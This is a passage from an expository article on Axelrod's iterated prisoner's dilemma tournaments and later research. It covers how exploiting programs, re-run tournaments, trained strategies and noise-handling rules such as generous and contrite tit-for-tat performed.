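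Axelrod also removed the known last round. Each match had a 0.346 percent chance of ending after any given move, so the continuation probability was w = 0.99654, far above the two thirds needed to make cooperation the best reply to tit-for-tat. He drew five match lengths at random from this distribution and used them for every pair. The lengths were 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds, an average of 151, so two steady cooperators averaged 453 points each per match and two steady defectors 151.

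Anyone could submit any program, including one written by someone else, but only Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat. It won again, averaging 434.7 points a match to 433.9 for the runner-up, Danny Champion. Over 63 matches, that is a lead of about 54 points, less than a program could gain or lose against a single opponent. Knight and colleagues used the surviving tournament code for their 2025 reproduction.

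Most contestants had taken the advice to be nice, and 39 of the 62 entries never defected first. Entrants averaged 2.6 points a round, compared with about 2.1 in the first tournament. Nice programs again tended to score higher, though the pattern was less clear than before. Fourteen of the top 15 programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom 15. The correlation between being nice and a program's score was 0.58, which leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained.

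Because so many programs were nice, how they reacted to an unprovoked defection mattered much more. Some contestants had learned from the first report that forgiveness works well, while others had read it and expected to meet forgiving programs they could exploit.

### How TESTER and TRANQUILIZER found soft opponents

TESTER, by David Gladstein, looks for opponents that don't retaliate. It defects in the first round and cooperates in the next two. If the opponent has defected by then, TESTER cooperates once more, which Axelrod calls an apology, and plays tit-for-tat for the rest of the match. If not, it defects in round 4 and every second round after that, but still apologizes if the opponent later defects. The first seven rounds show how differently tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats fare against TESTER.

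| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TESTER | D | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | C | C | C | C |
| | | | | | | | |
| TESTER | D | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |

Tit-for-tat responds to its opponent's opening defection by defecting in round 2, and both strategies cooperate in every round from round 3 on. Each averages 452 points, one point less than if neither had ever defected.

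Tit-for-two-tats never retaliates, because TESTER never defects twice in a row. From round 4 onward, TESTER gets 5 points in one round and 3 in the next, an average of 4. Tit-for-two-tats gets 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. Over the five match lengths, this pattern gives average scores of 603.4 for TESTER and 227.4 for tit-for-two-tats. Axelrod recorded exactly 227.4 for tit-for-two-tats.

The same weakness hurt the revised DOWNING program, which would have won the first tournament. Leslie Downing and Stanley Quayle each entered a version, and Steve Newman, who was eleven, entered a slightly modified one. TESTER returned their cooperation a little more than half the time, and all three programs calculated that they should go on cooperating. Each earned 227.4 points against TESTER, the same as tit-for-two-tats. None of the three finished higher than 38th in the second tournament.

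TRANQUILIZER, by Craig Feathers, waits longer before testing its opponent. It cooperates for the first dozen or two dozen rounds if the opponent does the same, then defects once. If the opponent keeps cooperating, TRANQUILIZER defects more often. As long as it is averaging at least 2.25 points a round, it never defects twice in a row, and it defects in at most a quarter of all rounds. At that maximum rate, an opponent that always cooperates would average 2.25 points a round, and TRANQUILIZER would average 3.5.

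Tit-for-two-tats again had no defense, since it reacts only to consecutive defections. It averaged 390 points against TRANQUILIZER, 63 below the score for steady cooperation. It lost 3 points for each defection it let pass, so TRANQUILIZER must have defected about 21 times in an average match. Tit-for-tat, which answered every defection, averaged 446.

### Where excess kindness and exploitation finished

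The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit-for-two-tats in the second tournament, and it came 24th. The programs that exploited it, TRANQUILIZER and TESTER, came 27th and 46th.

Like any test of an opponent, TESTER's was risky because some opponents never forgive. Over a match of average length, it earns about 150 points more against tit-for-two-tats than steady cooperation would, but against grim trigger it earns about 153 points instead of 453. TESTER therefore needs two opponents as soft as tit-for-two-tats to make up for one as unforgiving as grim trigger. TRANQUILIZER risks less because it cooperates for a while before defecting, but it too can provoke retaliation that it cannot stop. Axelrod reports that each of the two did better than tit-for-tat against fewer than a third of the programs.

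The most successful program that was not nice, by Paul Harrington, finished eighth. It was a version of tit-for-tat with a check for random opponents and a way of breaking out of alternating defections. It always defected in round 37 and then more and more often, but it gave up these extra defections if the opponent retaliated immediately. This careful exploitation came fairly close to matching tit-for-tat, averaging 425.5 points, about 9 fewer. It lost points partly because one opponent modeled the other player's behavior and eventually calculated that cooperating with Harrington's program was not worthwhile. Harrington's program earned 37 points fewer against that opponent than tit-for-tat did.

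Tit-for-two-tats would have risen only a few places if it had met neither TESTER nor TRANQUILIZER. It finished about 1,700 points behind tit-for-tat overall, and those two matches account for only 281 of those points. Other programs must have exploited it in similar ways. Axelrod found that programs' results against just five of the entries explained 96 percent of the variation in their overall scores. TESTER and TRANQUILIZER were two of the five, and tit-for-two-tats did just as well as tit-for-tat against the other three.

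The same strategy of forgiving more than tit-for-tat thus raised a player's score in the first tournament and lowered it in the second. Axelrod concluded that a player should forgive more when the main danger is a long exchange of retaliation, and less when it is an opponent who looks for easy victims. He thought that answering each defection with roughly one defection would work in many settings, but admitted that his evidence could not establish the best balance, because nobody had entered programs that differed only slightly from that ratio.

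### Why Axelrod thought tit-for-tat won

Axelrod attributed the result to tit-for-tat being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Niceness kept it out of unnecessary conflicts, retaliation discouraged opponents from continuing to defect, and forgiveness allowed cooperation to resume. Clarity, in his account, made it easy for an opponent to work out that cooperating was the only way to do well against it.

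The evidence for these properties is uneven. In the first tournament, every nice program outscored every program that was not nice, and niceness was strongly associated with success in the second. The evidence for prompt retaliation is that soft programs did badly against opponents such as TESTER. Forgiveness helped tit-for-tat against DOWNING, where grim trigger earned 390 points fewer, but the results of tit-for-two-tats show that a program can be too forgiving. Clarity is harder to assess because Axelrod had no measure of it, and short programs did no better on average than long ones. He argued that some elaborate programs behaved so unpredictably that opponents could not tell them from random play, and so had no reason to cooperate with them.

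How clear tit-for-tat is to its opponents also depends on what they already know. Axelrod suggested that tit-for-tat may have benefited because other contestants expected to meet it and designed their programs to get along with it. For this to help, an opponent must anticipate tit-for-tat, recognize it and see that exploiting it won't work. Everyone in the second tournament had read a report that named tit-for-tat as the winner and explained why it was hard to exploit. In the first tournament, GRAASKAMP explicitly checked for tit-for-tat, which shows how much such expectations could help. A tit-for-tat player could not count on the same treatment from opponents who had never heard of the strategy.

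To test how much the second tournament's result depended on the mix of entries, Axelrod recalculated it for six hypothetical tournaments. In five of them he multiplied the influence of one of the five representative programs by five, and in the sixth he multiplied the part of the results that those programs did not explain by the same factor. Tit-for-tat won five of the six and came second in the other. It did equally well when he simulated a series of later tournaments in which successful programs became more common.

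The exception was a tournament with many more programs like Jonathan Pinkley's, which estimates how its opponent responds to each outcome of a round and then plays whatever seems best. Robert Leyland's program, which came 49th in the real tournament, would have won this one. It cooperates early and then tests how much it can get away with. Pinkley's program formed a favorable estimate of it during the early cooperation, and Leyland's program scored 90 points more against Pinkley's than tit-for-tat did. All six calculations reweight results from the programs people happened to submit in 1980, so they don't show how tit-for-tat would do against kinds of opponent that nobody entered.

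Axelrod called tit-for-tat "very robust" but did not claim it was the best strategy. He saw the three programs that would have won his first tournament as a warning against assuming that strict retaliation always works best.

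## Later tournaments with other opponents and other scoring

Axelrod's six hypothetical tournaments changed how much each program counted but kept the same entries, payoffs and ranking method. Later researchers varied all of these. Tit-for-tat usually finished in the upper half of the table but seldom came first when most of its opponents were programs Axelrod had never seen.

### The first tournament in two stages

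Rapoport and colleagues kept the match scores from the first tournament and changed only the format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, and the program with the most points in each group went on to a three-way final. They worked out the result for all 756,756 ways of filling the groups, breaking ties at random. These five programs won most often:

| Program | Reached the final | Won the tournament |
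|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| Stein and Rapoport | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| Tit-for-tat | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Nydegger | 41.5% | 10.2% |
| Grofman | 31.0% | 10.0% |

Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, but won only about a quarter of its finals. Most finalists were nice programs that cooperated with each other in almost every round, so tiny differences decided the winner. The two most successful programs were the two that defect in the last two rounds.

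In one of the finals that Rapoport and colleagues describe, Stein and Rapoport's program beat tit-for-tat and Nydegger's program by one point. It earned 600 points against each of them and 596 against a copy of itself, which also defected at the end, for a total of 1,796. Tit-for-tat earned 600 against its copy, 600 against Nydegger's program and 595 against Stein and Rapoport's, for a total of 1,795. When neither of the programs that defected at the end reached the final, the nice finalists usually tied and the winner was chosen at random.

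The new format hurt tit-for-tat because its original victory depended on high scores against DOWNING and GRAASKAMP, which reached only 21 and 12 percent of the finals. But the programs that overtook it relied on the fixed match length of 200 rounds. Axelrod concealed the match length in the second tournament, so this approach could not work there, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry came ninth. The re-analysis is good evidence that the format affects who wins, but much weaker evidence that Tideman and Chieruzzi had found a better way to play.

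### Match wins and other payoffs

Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the same 15 programs by matches won. Tit-for-tat came last because it can't win a match, while FELD, which had come 11th on points, came first with 12 wins. The two rankings were essentially unrelated (correlation −0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation between points and wins was −0.45, though that tournament also had noise and a team of colluding entries. Rapoport and colleagues see no obvious reason to rank programs by points, and point out that soccer leagues don't rank teams by goals scored.

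The usual reply is that the players want points. The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma already represent everything a player cares about, whereas a goal matters to a soccer team because it helps to win the match. In a three-player example from Prentner's *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020), the player with the highest total, 7.0, loses both its matches, and the player that wins both has the lowest total, 5.75.

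Counting wins also rewards always-defect, which no opponent can outscore. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports tournaments with 176 strategies in which always-defect won about 162 of its 175 matches. None of the highest-scoring strategies was among the 15 with the most wins.

Some rivals care only about finishing ahead, but they are not playing a prisoner's dilemma. If a player's payoff is its lead over the opponent, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, and neither player can gain by cooperating. The reply therefore holds for any players who do face a prisoner's dilemma.

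Another of their objections, that a program's rank depends on matches it did not play in, is harder to answer. Tit-for-tat would have averaged 504 points regardless of how the other nice programs did against GRAASKAMP, but it would not have come first if they had done better in those matches. Its average is therefore better evidence of how well it plays than its rank is, although the average still depends on which opponents it met.

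Rapoport and colleagues also suspect that tit-for-tat might lose with different payoffs, and suggest T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200, though they did not run this tournament. If an opponent defects in the last round, tit-for-tat loses 201 points compared with mutual cooperation in that round, more than the 200 it would earn from a whole match of mutual cooperation. By the formula given earlier, cooperating is a best reply to tit-for-tat only if w is at least 199/201, which means an expected match length of about 100 rounds, compared with three under Axelrod's payoffs.

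### Rerunning the second tournament

Many of the programs in the second tournament made random choices, and Axelrod played only five matches between each pair. It was therefore unclear how much luck had contributed to tit-for-tat's narrow victory.

Knight and colleagues could answer this because the Fortran code for the 63 programs, including RANDOM, still exists. They changed it only as much as modern compilers required and connected it to the Axelrod library, an open-source Python collection of strategies. They then ran the tournament 25,000 times with the original match lengths.

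Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980, won 31 percent. Seven other programs won the rest. Tit-for-tat averaged 2.878 points a round to 2.861 for Borufsen's program, a difference of less than 3 points in a match of average length. Tit-for-tat was the strongest entry in this field, but with different random numbers, another program would have won Axelrod's tournament more than a third of the time.

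Borufsen's program normally plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can escape both mutual defection and alternating defections. Every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent seems random or very uncooperative. These additions address the weaknesses that made tit-for-tat lose points against JOSS and RANDOM in the first tournament. They didn't matter much in the second because most entrants were so cooperative, with the field as a whole cooperating in 75 percent of moves.

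Danny Champion's program, the original runner-up, fell to 12th place. Knight and colleagues found that its code did not reset the count of the opponent's cooperative moves at the start of each match. They corrected this bug for the reruns, but it is unclear whether it affected the result in 1980. Most other programs moved by three places or fewer. Scores against Axelrod's five representative programs again explained about 96 percent of the variation in overall scores.

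### New entrants and noise

Knight and colleagues next asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received more entries. They took 209 strategies from the library and added each one separately to the original field. Tit-for-tat won 177 of these 209 tournaments, Borufsen's program won 31, and one by Jim Graaskamp and Ken Katzen won the remaining one. None of the added strategies won, even though they included strategies that researchers had developed in the decades since.

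They then added every possible pair, trio and group of four, for nearly 79 million tournaments in all. Tit-for-tat won 72 percent of the tournaments with two newcomers, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four. It is unclear why the figure rises again with four. Newcomers won fewer than 2 percent of the tournaments even then.

The 85 percent success rate with one newcomer and the original 63 percent measure different things, although Knight and colleagues describe the first as an increase on the second. The 63 percent reflects luck from one rerun to the next. For the enlarged fields, they averaged scores over 250 repetitions, which removes most of the luck, so the 85 percent reflects which newcomer took part.

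Four newcomers are a small minority among 67 programs. Tit-for-tat did less well when Knight and colleagues changed the field more drastically or added noise, which in their tests is a small chance that a player makes the opposite of its intended move.

| Field | Tit-for-tat's rank | Best of the 1980 programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 field | 1st | Tit-for-tat, 1st |
| 1980 field with 1% noise | 28th | A program originally ranked 47th, 1st |
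| 1980 field plus entries from a 2012 tournament | 4th | Borufsen's, 2nd |
| 272 strategies | 57th | Borufsen's, 16th |
| 272 strategies with 1% noise | 70th | The program originally ranked 47th, 5th |
| 272 strategies with 5% noise | 69th | Dawes and Batell's, 3rd |

With 1 percent noise, cooperation in the original field fell from 75 to 65 percent. Tit-for-tat dropped to 28th, because one mistaken defection can start a long exchange of retaliation. Champion's program dropped to 44th, while Borufsen's stayed in the top ten. The winner cooperated in 61 percent of its moves and tit-for-tat in 70 percent. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this test is somewhat unfair to the original contestants, many of whom would have planned for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them.

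The entries in the third row come from a tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin held to test zero-determinant strategies. A generous strategy of this type won the combined tournament with 2.834 points a round, and tit-for-tat came fourth with 2.812. The difference is about 3 points in a match of average length, so tit-for-tat was closer to the winner than its rank suggests.

The field of 272 combines the 1980 programs with the 209 from the library. Tit-for-tat came 57th, in the top quarter. A variant called Omega TFT, designed to break out of alternating defections, came third. Borufsen had made a similar change to tit-for-tat in 1980 and gained nothing from it in that field. Several programs that finished in the middle or lower part of the 1980 table did much better in the larger and noisier tournaments. One of them, written by Robyn Dawes and Mark Batell according to the Axelrod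 library's *Overview of past Tournaments*, came 36th in 1980 and third among the 272 strategies with 5 percent noise. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of these programs were too elaborate for the cooperative conditions of 1980.

### Strategies trained to score points

Harper and colleagues used automated training to produce 11 of the top 16 strategies in the field of 272. They started with general forms that can represent many different strategies, such as a table of responses or a small neural network, and had a computer search for the settings that scored best against a large collection of opponents. Most of the training imitated natural selection. By default, the computer ran 500 generations, each time keeping the 10 best of 40 versions and making altered and recombined copies of them.

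The most successful strategy is a table with 64 entries that chooses the next move from the opponent's first two moves and the last two moves of each player. In 50,000 repetitions of the tournament with 176 strategies, it averaged 2.955 points a round and never finished below eighth. The 11 strategies with the highest median scores were all trained, and tit-for-tat did not win any of the repetitions.

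The top strategies never defect first, and they cooperate steadily with one another. They gain their advantage against weaker players. A memory-one strategy that came tenth is the easiest to follow, because four probabilities of cooperating describe it:

| After the previous round | Tit-for-tat | Trained strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 |
| Only the opponent defected | 0 | 0.52 |
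| Only the player defected | 1 | 0 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0.12 |

The trained strategy forgives a lone defection about half the time, so it is less likely than tit-for-tat to get into a long exchange of retaliation. The third line shows how it exploits opponents. After defecting against a cooperator, tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating, but the trained strategy keeps defecting until the opponent defects too. If an opponent defects once and then cooperates whatever happens, tit-for-tat punishes it for one round. The trained strategy either forgives the defection completely or, 48 percent of the time, scores 5 points in every remaining round while the opponent gets nothing.

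This behavior also helps against random play, where tit-for-tat cooperates half the time and averages 2.25 points a round. The trained strategy settles into cooperating about 20 percent of the time and averages 2.7 points a round in a long match. Against always-cooperate, neither strategy defects, so both earn only 3 points a round when constant defection would earn 5. This gap is the largest in tit-for-tat's record, and even the best trained strategies don't close it.

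Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, conclude that extorting weak opponents need not prevent stronger strategies from cooperating with each other. A strategy can do both if it can distinguish weak opponents from strong ones by their moves, and the more successful trained strategies generally use more than one round of history to do this.

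The trained strategies had an advantage in these tournaments because many of their opponents came from the same library as those in their training. Harper and colleagues accept that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. The results for the 1980 field support this, since no trained strategy would have won if it alone had been added to that field. Training suited the strategies to one collection of opponents, much as many contestants in 1980 wrote programs to get along with tit-for-tat.

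### What successful strategies have in common

Any single collection of strategies is somewhat arbitrary. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, tried to avoid this problem by drawing thousands of random fields from 195 strategies in the library. The fields ranged from 3 strategies to all 195, and matches lasted up to 200 rounds. Each field played four tournaments: a standard one, one with noise, one in which matches ended at random, and one with both.

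An earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), covered 45,686 tournaments. It measured success on a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last. Tit-for-tat's median in standard tournaments was 0.34, or about 35th place in a field of 100.

No strategy did well in every type of tournament. DBS, a strategy designed for noise, won at least half of the tournaments it entered with up to 10 percent noise, but it was only 13th in the standard ranking. Two other strategies reached the top 15 in standard tournaments by looking up the match length and defecting in the last two rounds, as Tideman and Chieruzzi's program had done in the first tournament.

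Glynatsi and colleagues used these results to revise Axelrod's advice. They agree that a strategy should be nice, at least when there is no noise or matches are long, and that it should reciprocate both cooperation and defection. They add that it should retaliate more readily in short matches and forgive more when there is noise. They depart from his advice not to be envious or too clever, because complicated strategies often did well and winners tended to be slightly envious, meaning that they tried to earn a little more than their opponents.

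Their last recommendation is to adapt to the other strategies in the tournament. Winners typically cooperated about as often as the average strategy there. Strategies that cooperated more tended to rank higher in standard tournaments and lower in noisy ones, with correlations of about 0.3 in each case.

These are associations within one library, and they don't show that a player would gain by aiming for the average rate of cooperation. How often a strategy cooperates depends partly on how its opponents treat it. There are clear exceptions. In the reruns of the second tournament, tit-for-tat cooperated in 92 percent of its moves, while the field averaged 75 percent. The winner among the 272 strategies cooperated in 76 percent of its moves, compared with an average of 63 percent. Both adjusted to individual opponents rather than to the field's average. Tit-for-tat does this automatically, since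 over a match it cooperates as often as its opponent does, give or take one move.

### Robust against which opponents?

A strategy's expected score in a tournament is the average of its scores against each kind of opponent, weighted by how common that kind is. Changing the weights can therefore reverse a ranking even if the result of every match stays the same. A robust strategy keeps doing well as the weights vary, but researchers can test whether a strategy is robust only if they specify which opponents are possible and how much their shares can vary.

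In a field made up only of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, with matches of 200 rounds, a tit-for-tat player earns 600 points a match whatever the mixture. An always-defect player entering that field earns 204 points from each tit-for-tat player and 1,000 from each unconditional cooperator, so its average exceeds tit-for-tat's only when unconditional cooperators make up about half of the field or more.

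For most rivals, the gains from exploiting the softer programs in the original 1980 field fell well short of the losses from the other programs' retaliation. The gains still did not cover the losses when Knight and colleagues added a few outsiders. The library contains more opponents that a patient strategy can exploit safely, and tit-for-tat gives up those gains. Tit-for-tat can still be a reasonable choice for a player who expects to meet mostly retaliatory opponents and to make few mistakes.

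## Mistakes and the safe amount of forgiveness

Tit-for-tat dropped from first place to 28th in the 1980 field when Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1 percent chance of going wrong. These errors lower its score mainly against opponents that retaliate as readily as it does. The effect is easiest to follow in a match between two tit-for-tat players.

### How one mistake turns into a feud

In the match below, both players use tit-for-tat. An asterisk marks a move where the first player meant to cooperate but defected by mistake.

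| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | C | C | D* | C | D | C | D | D* | D | D | 24 |
| Second player | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | D | D | 19 |

In round 4, the second player copies the first's mistaken defection, while the first copies the second's cooperation. They swap moves in round 5 and keep taking turns to defect. Each gets 5 points every two rounds instead of the 6 they would get by cooperating. The second mistake happens in round 8, when the first player defects instead of cooperating and the second defects as expected. Each then copies the other's defection, and both keep defecting until another mistake happens.

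A mistake can also end the feud. If the second player had cooperated by accident in round 8, both would have cooperated in that round and every round after it. While the players are alternating, a mistake is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or to mutual defection. A mistake during either of those leads back to alternation. The players therefore spend half their time alternating in the long run, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Each averages

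½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points a round,

which is what two players who choose at random would earn. Rarer mistakes make each phase last longer, but they don't change the share of time the players spend in each. This is why Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

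The result applies to the long run. In a match of limited length, the rate of mistakes matters a good deal because the players start out cooperating. If each move goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that a tit-for-tat player cooperates in round n against another is ½[1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ]. Over 200 rounds, each player can expect about 580 points if one move in a thousand goes wrong, 492 if one in a hundred does, and 458 if one in twenty does. Two unconditional cooperators can expect about 598 points each if one move in a hundred goes wrong.

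Without mistakes, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself in a sufficiently long game, but rare mistakes change this. Always-cooperate then earns close to 3 points a round against tit-for-tat, while another tit-for-tat player earns only 2.25 in the long run. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, attribute the difference to long, damaging vendettas that unconditional cooperators avoid. Mistakes don't make tit-for-tat exploitable, since an opponent still loses by defecting on purpose, but they do make two tit-for-tat players lose much of the cooperation they both wanted.

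### Two limits on generosity

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Generous tit-for-tat does this by forgiving each defection with probability g. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that this kind of generosity could establish itself in simulated populations, a result Discover magazine called the Viennese Golden Mean.

If g is too high, defecting starts to pay. Consider an opponent in a long match who defects once and then goes back to cooperating. As with strict tit-for-tat, the defection gains T − R, or 2 points, and retaliation costs R − S, or 3 points, but generous tit-for-tat retaliates only with probability 1 − g. The opponent breaks even when 2 = 3(1 − g), so single defections don't pay as long as

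g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

An opponent who defects in every round gets 5 points whenever generous tit-for-tat lets the last defection pass and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4g. Steady cooperation is worth 3, so permanent defection doesn't pay as long as

g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

The lower limit applies. At g = 0.4, permanent defection averages only 2.6 points, but alternating between defection and cooperation averages 3.1. Retaliation takes 3 points from an opponent who has gone back to cooperating and 4 from one who is still defecting, so an alternating opponent is harder to deter.

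The two limits are equal in a simpler version of the game that biologists often use, where cooperating has a cost c and gives the other player a benefit b. Both limits are then 1 − c/b, the value that Baek and colleagues use to define generous tit-for-tat. A player can therefore safely forgive more when the benefit of cooperation is larger relative to its cost.

Less forgiveness is safe in shorter matches, because the match may end before the opponent faces retaliation. If each round is followed by another with probability w, the limit for single defections becomes 1 − (T − R)/[w(R − S)]. This is about 0.26 when w is 0.9 and zero when w is two thirds, where even strict tit-for-tat only just deters defection.

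### What the generosity costs

Molander concluded that a player can be generous in this way without risking exploitation by the other party. That is right in the sense that no opponent gains by defecting, but a defector can still hurt the generous player. At g = 1/3, an opponent who always defects averages 2.33 points a round, less than the 3 it could have had, while the generous player averages 0.67. Over 200 rounds, the expected score is about 133 to 469. This puts the generous player 67 points below the security level, whereas tit-for-tat without mistakes falls at most 1 point below it.

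The table shows how the benefit and the cost change with g. The second column gives the long-run average of two players with the same g when 1 percent of moves go wrong. The last two columns leave out mistakes.

| g | Against a copy, 1% noise | Against always-defect | Always-defect's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 2.83 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
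| 0.2 | 2.95 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 (always-cooperate) | 2.99 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

A little forgiveness brings most of the benefit. Letting one defection in ten pass recovers nearly nine tenths of the points lost to feuds, and loses a tenth of a point per round against an unconditional defector. Going from one in ten to one in three adds only 0.06 points against a copy of itself and more than triples the loss to the defector. One third is the most a player can forgive without rewarding defection, and a player who expects to meet some unconditional defectors should usually forgive less. More forgiveness is worthwhile when mistakes are more common, because a feud that ends slowly is then more likely to overlap with the next mistake.

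### Contrition

Generous tit-for-tat forgives defections regardless of who defected first. Contrite tit-for-tat takes this into account, so a player who defects without provocation, even by accident, accepts one round of punishment without retaliating. Otherwise the player responds to defections as tit-for-tat does.

Win-stay, lose-shift uses a different rule. It repeats its last move if that move earned T or R, and switches if it earned P or S. As four numbers it is (1, 0, 0, 1), which means that it cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones. Both strategies restore cooperation quickly after a mistake in round 3:

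| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat | C | C | D* | C | C | C |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| | | | | | | |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D* | D | C | C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | C | D | C | C |

The contrite players each get 5 points over rounds 3 and 4, one less than if nothing had gone wrong. The player who erred has in effect compensated the other. Against always-defect, contrite tit-for-tat plays like tit-for-tat and loses only one point, so it avoids the losses that come with generosity.

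This depends on the players agreeing about who was at fault. They can agree when one defects by accident and both see it, but not when one misreads the other's cooperation as a defection. The player who misread it retaliates, and the other sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates too. Each believes the other is at fault, so neither is contrite, and they take turns defecting just as two tit-for-tat players would.

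Contrition also repairs only the contrite player's own mistakes. If a tit-for-tat opponent defects by accident, contrite tit-for-tat punishes it, the opponent copies the punishment, and the retaliation continues. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the repairs in tournaments and simulations and found that how well they worked depended on the opponent. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat did even better against those who had, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

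### Win-stay, lose-shift

*A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported that win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, did unexpectedly well in simulations of evolving populations. Nowak and Sigmund attributed its success to correcting occasional mistakes and exploiting unconditional cooperators, whom tit-for-tat never exploits.

A win-stay, lose-shift player starts exploiting always-cooperate when it defects by mistake. The defection earns 5 points, so the player repeats it until another mistake by either side sends it back to cooperating. When mistakes are rare, the player spends half the match exploiting the cooperator and averages 4 points a round. Win-stay, lose-shift is the only repair described here that recovers any of tit-for-tat's largest shortfall.

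Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against always-defect. Cooperating earns the player 0, so it switches to defection, which earns 1, and then it switches back. It averages 0.5 points a round, half the security level, while always-defect averages 3, as much as an opponent gets by cooperating with win-stay, lose-shift throughout. In a match that may end after any round, the defector comes out slightly ahead of such a cooperator because each 5 arrives before the 1 that follows it. The strategy is therefore slightly exploitable with these payoffs. It would not be exploitable in a sufficiently long game if 2R were greater than T + P. In the version with costs and benefits, this means that the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Baek and colleagues find that once the cost exceeds half the benefit, always-defect earns more against win-stay, lose-shift players than they earn from each other.

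These are the long-run averages when mistakes are very rare:

| Strategy | Against a copy | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Always-defect's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |

Nowak and Sigmund thought win-stay, lose-shift seemed more robust than tit-for-tat, while Wu and Axelrod concluded that it "is not robust". Judging by the table, both could be right about their own opponents, because the strategy gains where unconditional cooperators are common and loses where unconditional defectors are. Contrite tit-for-tat has no such weakness in the table, but its figures are for games in which both players always know who erred.

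### Accident or probe?

A player who sees a lone defection usually can't tell whether it was an accident or a test. If it was an accident, forgiving it prevents a feud in which each player would lose half a point a round. But forgiveness encourages a player who was testing to defect more, as TESTER did against tit-for-two-tats.

A single defection is weak evidence of whether a partner defected by mistake or on purpose. Suppose nine partners in ten always mean to cooperate but defect by mistake in 1 percent of rounds, while the tenth defects in 10 percent of rounds. If a partner defects in round 1, the chance that this is the habitual defector is about 53 percent. A second defection in round 2 raises it to 92 percent. If the first defection comes only after 20 rounds of cooperation, the chance is 14 percent. A longer history makes the two types easier to tell apart, but a player who waits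 for it loses 3 points each time a deliberate defection goes unanswered, and a patient prober can build up a good record before starting to defect.

Au and Nau's *Accident or Intention* addresses the problem with symbolic noise detection. The program learns regularities in how the opponent plays and treats a move that breaks a well-established pattern as a probable accident. If the anomaly persists, the program treats it as a change in the opponent's behavior and updates its model. DBS, which did so well in Glynatsi and colleagues' noisy tournaments, works this way. It needs an opponent whose behavior is regular enough for a mistake to stand out, so it has less evidence to use when the opponent makes many random choices.

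Generous tit-for-tat doesn't need to identify why an opponent defected, because defections don't benefit the opponent on average as long as g, the probability of forgiving one, is at most one third. Because it forgives at random, its opponents can't predict which defections will go unpunished, whereas opponents of tit-for-two-tats can. Some strategies with longer memories also recover from mistakes without being open to exploitation. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes one by Yi and colleagues.

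### How people cope with noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle this uncertainty. They had 384 participants at Harvard play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a new partner each time. Each match had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, giving an expected length of eight rounds. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the session.

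In most sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players were told when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the intended one. For the highest benefit, Fudenberg and colleagues also ran sessions with an error rate of 1/16 and with no errors. The figures below come from the last four matches of each session, when players had some experience.

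| Benefit ÷ cost | Error rate | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
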